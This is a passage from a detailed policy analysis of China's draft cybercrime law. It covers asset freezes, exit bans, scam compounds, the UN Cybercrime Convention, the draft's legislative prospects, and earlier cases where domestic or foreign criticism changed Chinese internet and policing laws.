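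Article 15 of the sanctions law also allows countermeasures against foreigners who carry out or support acts that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The acts need not take place online or involve anything false. According to the Library of Congress, the amended Cybersecurity Law also allows the police ministry to freeze the assets of foreigners whose activities endanger China's cybersecurity and have grave consequences.

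Article 55 would still add to the sanctions law, because it applies directly to speech and includes harm to the "public interest", which the sanctions law does not. It might cover a foreign analyst who overestimated a Chinese bank's bad loans. Only State Council departments can add names to the sanctions law's list, but article 55 doesn't specify the level of government, so later rules might give the power to provinces. The draft may be milder in one respect, because article 55 doesn't rule out a lawsuit, while decisions under the sanctions law are final. But a lawsuit would probably fail, because Chinese courts refuse cases about acts of state in foreign affairs.

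### Could a foreign company lose lawful revenue?

Nie warns that if the authorities accused a foreign company of breaking the new rules, they could "easily" reclassify its legitimate income as criminal proceeds and expropriate it immediately. Article 54 doesn't support most of this warning. It applies to crimes such as fraud, gambling and distributing obscene material, so a late registration or an unlabelled AI picture would not trigger it. It covers only the proceeds of the crime and whatever the offender bought with them, and the state could not keep any of this property until a court had heard the case.

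A freeze, however, would come before the hearing. For example, a Singaporean games company might have 80 million yuan in a Shanghai bank. If the police suspected that some players were gambling with the game's virtual coins and that the company was taking a share, they could freeze the account while they investigated. Article 54 sets no time limit on a freeze and has no rule for separating suspect money from ordinary sales. Even if the company later won in court, it might be unable to pay its staff in the meantime.

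Chinese courts can already confiscate the proceeds of certain crimes when the suspect has fled abroad, and judicial rules from 2017 list telecom and online fraud among those crimes. The court must publish a notice for six months, and other people with a claim to the property can take part in the proceedings. Article 54 of the draft requires confiscation to be lawful, which presumably means following this procedure, although the draft doesn't mention the procedure.

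The risk to lawful revenue is greater under other articles. Article 55 would let the authorities freeze any property a foreigner has in China, whether or not it came from a crime, but it doesn't mention confiscation. If a foreign company sold unapproved VPN subscriptions to Chinese users, articles 2 and 58 would allow the police to fine it up to ten times its gains without a trial. Police in Chengde interpreted "illegal gains" so broadly that they took a programmer's wages because he had worked through a VPN. In 2025 China's top prosecutors began a campaign against local authorities that seize money from businesses in other regions to raise revenue, so officials in Beijing know this abuse happens. A foreign company with money in China has reason to worry about long freezes and large police fines, but the draft doesn't allow the immediate expropriation that Nie describes.

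### Leaving and entering China

Article 56 would allow an exit ban only after a criminal punishment for an offence against the third chapter committed online across the border, so a short detention for an inaccurate post could not lead to one. The police would also have to consider the circumstances of the crime and the need to prevent another. Human Rights Watch leaves out the requirement of a criminal punishment for such an offence and mentions the bans just after its sentence about 15 days in detention, so a reader might conclude that a short detention could lead to a ban.

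The conviction requirement substantially protects someone who has only annoyed the local police. It protects political writers less, because Chinese courts convict people for what they write. The draft also doesn't define "across the border", so a man in Hefei who posts on X might be covered because the company is American. If a court convicted him over the posts, the city police could impose the ban without going back to the court.

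Foreigners would have less protection than citizens. CADE's *China proposes stricter cybercrime law including post-sentence exit bans* says people convicted of cybercrime could be denied entry, but article 56 covers "unlawful" as well as criminal conduct, so the authorities would not need a conviction. They could refuse a visa to a security researcher for publishing a flaw in a Chinese router too early. Most countries have wide discretion over whom they admit, and a refused visa is usually less serious than an exit ban.

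China's existing exit bans are broader than article 56 in some ways. Caixin's *China to Reinforce Law With Exit Ban on Telecom Fraud Suspects* (2022) reported that the fraud law, then still before the legislature, would let immigration officers stop travellers linked to areas with severe telecom fraud if they had no credible reason for the trip. Such a ban would come before any trial. The Chongqing government's *Prohibited Exit Situations* (2026) lists other people who may not leave, including criminal suspects and people barred by a court because of an unsettled civil case. Foreigners can also be stopped from leaving on these grounds.

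The State Council went further in July 2026, four months after Human Rights Watch published its statement. Under rules in force since September 15, officials can bar citizens from leaving China for six months to three years after they return if they did something illegal abroad that endangered national security or interests. The rules don't require a conviction. A national department can make the decision, as can the person's home province once a Chinese embassy or consulate has verified the facts (Mok, 2026, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*). The authorities must normally give written reasons and explain the available remedies, but they can withhold this information if notice would affect national security or a criminal investigation (Zhou, 2026, *China's new exit and entry regulation*).

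Luo Daiqing had a trial, but officials might now, without going to court, stop a student who posted similar cartoons from returning to university in Minnesota if they considered the posts illegal and harmful to the country.

In an official explanation republished by the brokerage Webull, the government justified the rules by citing illegal transfers of technology and Chinese people deceived into going abroad to work in gambling or fraud. The authorities had apparently stopped people from leaving the country over technology even before the rules. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that studies export controls, cites reports that in March 2026 they barred the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving, in connection with Meta's acquisition of Manus. The authorities would keep all these powers if the cybercrime draft were dropped.

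### The scam compounds

Chinese police have good reason to want powers over crime committed abroad. Gangs in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos run guarded compounds where workers, many of them Chinese, cheat people online. Some workers went for the money, while others answered false job advertisements and then could not leave. The UN human rights office reported in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be forced to work in scams. In January 2025 a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, flew to Thailand for what he thought was a film job, and traffickers took him to a compound across the border in Myanmar. Thai police recovered him within days, after his girlfriend's appeal spread on Chinese social media.

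China has relied on its neighbours because arrests inside China would not reach the people who run these places. Authorities in Myanmar handed over some 41,000 suspects in 2023, according to Chinese police. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born head of the Prince Group, a large conglomerate, and sent him to China. American prosecutors had charged him three months earlier with running compounds that used forced labour, and were seeking to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. Chen had held Cambodian citizenship. Article 54 suits a case like this, in which a foreign national may have put scam money into Chinese flats, companies or shares.

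Exit bans could help too. Someone who has served a sentence for recruiting workers for a scam compound may still know its managers, and a ban would make it harder to go back to them. But a ban would be unfair to a man traffickers had forced to send scam messages, so the law should require police to ask about coercion before imposing one. Article 56 would let them consider coercion as one of the circumstances of the crime.

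The Myanmar handovers and Chen's arrest took place without the draft law, so the argument for new powers mainly concerns money and repeat offenders. That argument doesn't justify article 55, because false reports about China's sovereignty don't help scam compounds, and article 54 already covers the fraud.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Under article 52, Chinese police would cooperate with other countries under treaties that China has joined, or on the basis of reciprocity where there is no treaty. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024, may eventually become one of those treaties. China signed it in Hanoi in October 2025 but had not ratified it by October 20, 2026, according to the page *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The convention was also not among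 the items approved at the NPC Standing Committee session that closed on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

The convention is not yet binding. According to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, it needs 40 parties, and by late October only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, out of about 95 signatories. The United States had not signed. The European Parliament's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2026) records that members approved the EU's participation in May by 497 votes to 91.

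Countries that join the convention must criminalize hacking, online fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, if they have not already. They must also help each other collect electronic evidence of the crimes it lists and of any other "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Human Rights Watch and other rights groups oppose the convention largely because each government decides which acts are serious crimes. China's offence of "picking quarrels" normally carries up to five years in prison, so Beijing could use the convention to ask another country for a blogger's emails. It could not use the convention to investigate someone who faced only a fine under the cybercrime draft, because the convention covers only crimes. The groups also object that the convention requires intrusive powers, such as intercepting messages, and leaves most safeguards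 to national law.

Technology companies joined rights groups in opposing the UN cybercrime convention, according to Dawn's *More than 60 UN members sign cybercrime treaty opposed by rights groups* (2025). One fear is that governments will use its hacking provisions against honest security researchers. The convention allows countries to require dishonest intent but doesn't oblige them to. Azerbaijan's reservation limits the offence of illegal access to people who breach security measures to obtain data or for another dishonest purpose. China could make a similar declaration if it ratified the convention.

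Supporters of the convention point out that it bars governments from interpreting it as permission to suppress human rights. A country may refuse to hand over evidence if the alleged act would not be a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. These clauses would probably protect a Chinese blogger in Norway, but they would be much less reliable in Laos, whose government is close to Beijing and would decide for itself whether to refuse.

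## Where does the draft stand, and has criticism changed Chinese drafts before?

As of December 5, 2026, there was no sign that the draft law had reached China's legislature. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology rules, has listed it as "processing consultation" since comments closed on March 2. This status means the police ministry is officially still reviewing the comments.

### The 2026 plans and agendas

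The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee released their 2026 legislative plans on the same day in May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), and the two plans treat the draft differently. The State Council lists 14 bills it intends to send to the Standing Committee and another 28 it is preparing to send, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The cybercrime law is 27th in the second group. The police ministry also has to finish two bills in the first group, on road traffic and on exit and entry.

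The Standing Committee's plan doesn't name the cybercrime law. It lists 34 bills for deliberation, then a reserve of 22 laws and four broader subjects for research and drafting. The cybercrime law had been a reserve item for years, according to NPC Observer, so its absence looks like a demotion.

But the committee can take up a bill that its plan leaves out. The plan allows for additions that national security or the Communist Party's decisions require, and the committee's April agenda included the revision of the National Defence Mobilisation Law, which the plan doesn't name. That revision was among the State Council's 14 priority bills, so the State Council's ranking may be the better guide. That ranking doesn't suggest that the cybercrime law is close either.

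The agendas of the committee's meetings also suggest that the draft has not reached it. The February sessions came too early, because the ministry was still collecting comments. In NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), the headline bills for April concerned prisons, social welfare, defence mobilisation, state-owned enterprises, water and agriculture, and those highlighted for June concerned finance, the central bank, procurement and trademarks. The full agendas for the August and November sessions do not include the cybercrime law, although the road traffic bill reached the committee in August.

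A December session could still change this. The committee had announced no December agenda by December 5, which is normal. Xinhua's *Top legislature schedules session for December* (2025) shows that the committee announced its December 2025 meeting only a week before it opened.

### Could it pass by late 2027?

In March 2026 Nie predicted that China would probably enact the law by late 2027. Nie reasoned that the draft is in the Standing Committee's five-year plan and the current legislative term is about to end. The committee's term runs until March 2028.

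The plan only weakly supports that date. It puts the cybercrime law in Category II, for bills that the drafters should submit when conditions are ripe. The law had already spent years in reserve without reaching the committee. Nie also wrote two months before the 2026 plans came out.

Recent laws give a rough idea of how long a bill takes to pass once the legislature receives it. The fraud law took less than 11 months from its first reading in October 2021 to its passage in September 2022. The Cybersecurity Law took about 16 months, and the latest revision of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law took about 22. At the fraud law's pace, the State Council would have to submit the cybercrime bill by about February 2027 for it to pass that year. At the pace of the other two, the bill would not have passed before the end of the term even if the State Council had submitted it in December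 2026.

Late 2027 is therefore possible but looks optimistic. The best argument for Nie's date is that the ministry has now published a complete text, which it had not done in the earlier years when the draft was in reserve. A new scandal over scam compounds might also lead the Party to hurry.

Nie expects economic agencies that want to attract foreign investment to press for softer details, but thinks the draft's emphasis on prevention will survive. The delay gives those agencies more time. But long waits are ordinary for bills in this category, so the delay isn't evidence that the agencies are succeeding or that criticism from abroad has had any effect.

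### The separate draft on online abuse

On July 29, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft law against "network violence" (网络暴力), or online abuse, and took comments until August 28. This draft overlaps with articles 48 and 49 of the cybercrime draft, which deal with online abuse through protection orders and warnings.

The internet regulator's text covers the subject in far more detail. Suppose a student's classmates keep posting her home address with threats. She could tell the platform, which would have to act promptly to stop the abuse. If it didn't, and she faced harm that would be hard to repair, she could ask a local court for an injunction under article 37. Her parents or her school could apply for her if threats prevented her from applying. If the police decided not to punish the classmates, they could still issue a warning letter under article 40, describing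 what each classmate had done, forbidding further abuse and setting out the legal consequences.

Using a court is an improvement on article 48 of the cybercrime draft, which would have the authorities issue orders to the platform. The warning letters are more questionable. Li Huaisheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told CCTV News that the letters would fill a gap, because the police now have no response to abuse that is too minor to punish. But article 40 gives the recipient no way to contest a letter, and the police have misused written warnings before, as when they reprimanded Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor.

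The definition of abuse is also broad, covering "concentrated" posts against organisations as well as people, including posts that "provoke confrontation". A chemical company facing hundreds of angry posts about a leak could argue that it was a victim. The legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng told CCTV News that the words "concentrated or sustained" exclude occasional remarks, and that the draft tries to balance punishing abuse with protecting normal speech and public criticism. That wording would protect a lone critic more than a large group of people with good reason to be angry.

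Chinese internet users seem to have welcomed the proposal. Du (2026) reports in *Internet platforms violating rules may face fines up to 10 million yuan*, published by the state-run Global Times, that it drew support on Weibo, where its hashtag passed 7.8 million views within about a day. Views are a poor measure of approval, and Weibo removes some criticism, but the draft responds to real suffering. Du cites the case of Liu Xuezhou, a 17-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after many strangers attacked him online.

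The new draft covers the same abuse as articles 48 and 49 of the cybercrime draft. The legislature has little reason to pass two sets of rules, so it might delete those articles or reduce them to a reference to the other law. The police ministry would then lose one of the more easily defended parts of its draft. The new draft would also have the internet regulator coordinate work against online abuse, with the police in a supporting role, whereas the police would lead under the cybercrime draft.

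It is unclear whether the online abuse draft or the cybercrime draft will pass first. "Governing online violence" is one of the four subjects in the Standing Committee's reserve, but the State Council's plan doesn't name a law on it. The State Council's plan does name the cybercrime law, which isn't among the four reserve subjects. CMS links the online abuse draft to the Standing Committee's plan, which gives that draft some claim to priority, but neither draft was on the November agenda.

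Dropping the cybercrime draft would not remove the controls it shares with the online abuse draft. Article 13 of the online abuse draft would require platforms to recheck the identity of "abnormal" accounts whenever they found a risk of abuse, through the national network identity service or by other means. But article 22 contains a safeguard missing from the police ministry's cybercrime draft. A platform that restricted an account over online abuse would have to give the reason, explain how to appeal, and lift the restriction at once if the appeal succeeded. The State Council's plan also prioritizes revising the general rules for internet services, another text with repeated identity checks. The State Council can issue those rules without a vote in the legislature.

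### What happened to the 2015 submission

Human Rights Watch has tried to change a Chinese internet law before. In August 2015 it wrote to the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission about the first draft of the Cybersecurity Law. Human Rights Watch did not ask the legislature to abandon that draft. It asked for substantial revision, above all the removal of four requirements, and it criticised several other provisions. The legislature passed the law in November 2016, and DigiChina's translation shows what became of each point:

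| Subject | Article in the 2015 draft | What Human Rights Watch said | Law passed in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship by companies | 40–43 | Remove | Kept in articles 47 and 50 |
| Real-name registration | 20 | Remove | Kept in article 24, which also names instant messaging |
| Storing data in China | 31 | Remove | Kept in article 37, with a narrower description of who must comply |
| Help for the police | 23 | Remove | Kept in article 28, without the word "necessary" |
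| Monitoring of "network security incidents" | 17 | The term has no definition | Kept in article 21, still without a definition; companies must store logs for at least six months |
| Local restrictions on internet service | 50 | Governments could cut access in the name of state security | Kept in article 58, if the State Council decides or approves |

All four requirements stayed in the final law, and some became stricter. The only visible concession was on data storage. The draft applied this duty to "critical information infrastructure", including the networks of internet companies with many users, and Human Rights Watch objected that the phrase could cover most of the industry. The final law doesn't mention such companies. It defines the infrastructure by the harm that damage to it could cause, and leaves the exact scope to the State Council.

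Human Rights Watch can't take much credit for this change, because foreign companies wanted it too. They had far more at stake in where they stored their data, and business groups from several countries lobbied against the law. The concession also didn't last, because the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 extended the storage duty to companies that handle large amounts of personal data, whether or not they run critical infrastructure.

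In November 2016, as China's legislature prepared to pass the Cybersecurity Law, Human Rights Watch's China director, Sophie Richardson, said the authorities had made no meaningful changes to it despite more than a year of concern from companies and rights groups.

### The clause on hurt feelings

A later consultation had a better result. In September 2023 the Standing Committee published a draft revision of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law. One clause would have let the police detain people for wearing clothes or symbols in public that harmed the "spirit of the Chinese nation" or hurt its "feelings". The clause also covered speech and articles. The usual penalty would have been five to ten days in detention or a fine of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan.

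Many readers thought of a case from the previous summer, when police in Suzhou took away a young woman who was being photographed in a kimono. Law professors, including Lao Dongyan and Zhao Hong, publicly asked who would decide what hurt the nation's feelings. Nearly 100,000 people sent the legislature about 126,000 comments on the draft as a whole, an unusually large response.

The legislature dropped both phrases from the second draft, which it considered in June 2024. The final law of June 2025 instead punishes people who wear clothes or symbols that glorify wars of aggression, but only if they ignore a request to stop and cause a "bad social influence". People should now be able to wear an ordinary kimono without being punished, though they might still be punished for wearing an imperial Japanese army uniform.

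This is the clearest case of public criticism changing a Chinese draft on policing and speech, and the criticism was mostly domestic. Foreign newspapers were largely reporting a debate that Chinese lawyers and internet users had started. The clause was also easy to give up, because it affected what anyone might wear, it embarrassed the government, and the police lost little without it. The same revision kept the offence of "picking quarrels", which is at least as vague.

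The episode is relevant to article 28 of the cybercrime draft, on false information, because it recently showed that the legislature will narrow a vague speech offence when enough people object. In the same revision, the legislature limited the rumour offence to deliberate acts. A Chinese lawyer could ask for the same one-word limit in article 28 without questioning the need to fight fraud.

### The network identity rules

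The 2024 consultation on the national network identity service had a less encouraging result. The police ministry and the internet regulator published draft rules for the service that July and took comments for a month. Lao objected again, and Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, warned that the system could make people afraid to use the internet. Censors removed some of the criticism, and other academics defended the plan in state media.

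The ministry kept the system. Its draft had already described the service as voluntary, and the final rules of May 2025 added a promise of equal treatment for people who don't join. That promise helps users whose bank or favourite game pushes them to use the app, but it doesn't address the critics' main worry, state surveillance.

The Standing Committee had the final decision on the clause on hurt feelings, while the ministries that wanted the identity rules could approve them on their own. The cybercrime draft also needs the committee's approval, which is mildly good news for its critics. The committee usually publishes a bill for comment after the first reading, so Chinese lawyers, users and Human Rights Watch would probably get another chance to object.

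### When has foreign pressure worked?

Foreign governments have had some success in changing Chinese drafts, mostly when their objections were also commercial. The first draft of the Counterterrorism Law, in 2014, would have required technology companies to give the authorities access to their encryption and keep their servers and user data in China. In March 2015 President Barack Obama said that he had raised the matter with Xi Jinping, and that China would have to change the plan if it wanted to do business with the United States. The legislature passed the law that December without the encryption "backdoors" or the local storage rule. Chinese officials did not credit Obama, and Chinese companies with customers abroad had their own reasons to dislike backdoors. Still, the timing of the changes and the provisions dropped suggest that American pressure helped.

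The government has also abandoned an entire internet control. In 2009 the industry ministry ordered computer makers to include Green Dam, a program that filtered websites, with every new PC sold in China. Chinese users mocked it, researchers in Michigan found serious security flaws in it, and American officials complained that the order might break trade rules. On June 30, the day before the order was to take effect, the ministry postponed it indefinitely. A ministerial order requiring a badly written program was easier to abandon than a bill in a five-year plan. Green Dam is still the closest precedent for what Human Rights Watch wants, but the reversal took domestic ridicule, foreign pressure and an industry that didn't want to comply.

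In March 2024, the internet regulator exempted many routine transfers from its rules on sending data abroad. Foreign companies had long complained about the rules, and foreign investment was falling sharply. The change fits Nie's expectation that the economic agencies will be the ones to soften the cybercrime draft.

These cases are few, and nobody outside the government can see why officials changed their minds, but they suggest that Human Rights Watch is asking other governments to press for the outcome they are least likely to get. Beijing has narrowed clauses and dropped individual requirements, but it has rarely abandoned a planned security law because foreigners objected on human rights grounds. Governments would probably achieve more by asking for particular changes, such as an exception for emergency security tests, a written guarantee for companies' VPNs, or a time limit on freezing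 a foreign firm's account.

Those requests would mainly help businesses. A clearer rule on corporate VPNs would not help a blogger in Anhui, and foreign governments have less to offer Beijing in exchange for a narrower offence of publishing false information. Chinese law professors have had more success on that subject. Open support from abroad could hurt them, because nationalists already accuse critics like Lao of serving foreign interests. Governments could reduce that risk by quoting China's own standards, including the word "deliberately" in the rumour offence and the appeal rights in the fraud law, which Chinese lawyers can cite without relying on a foreign source.
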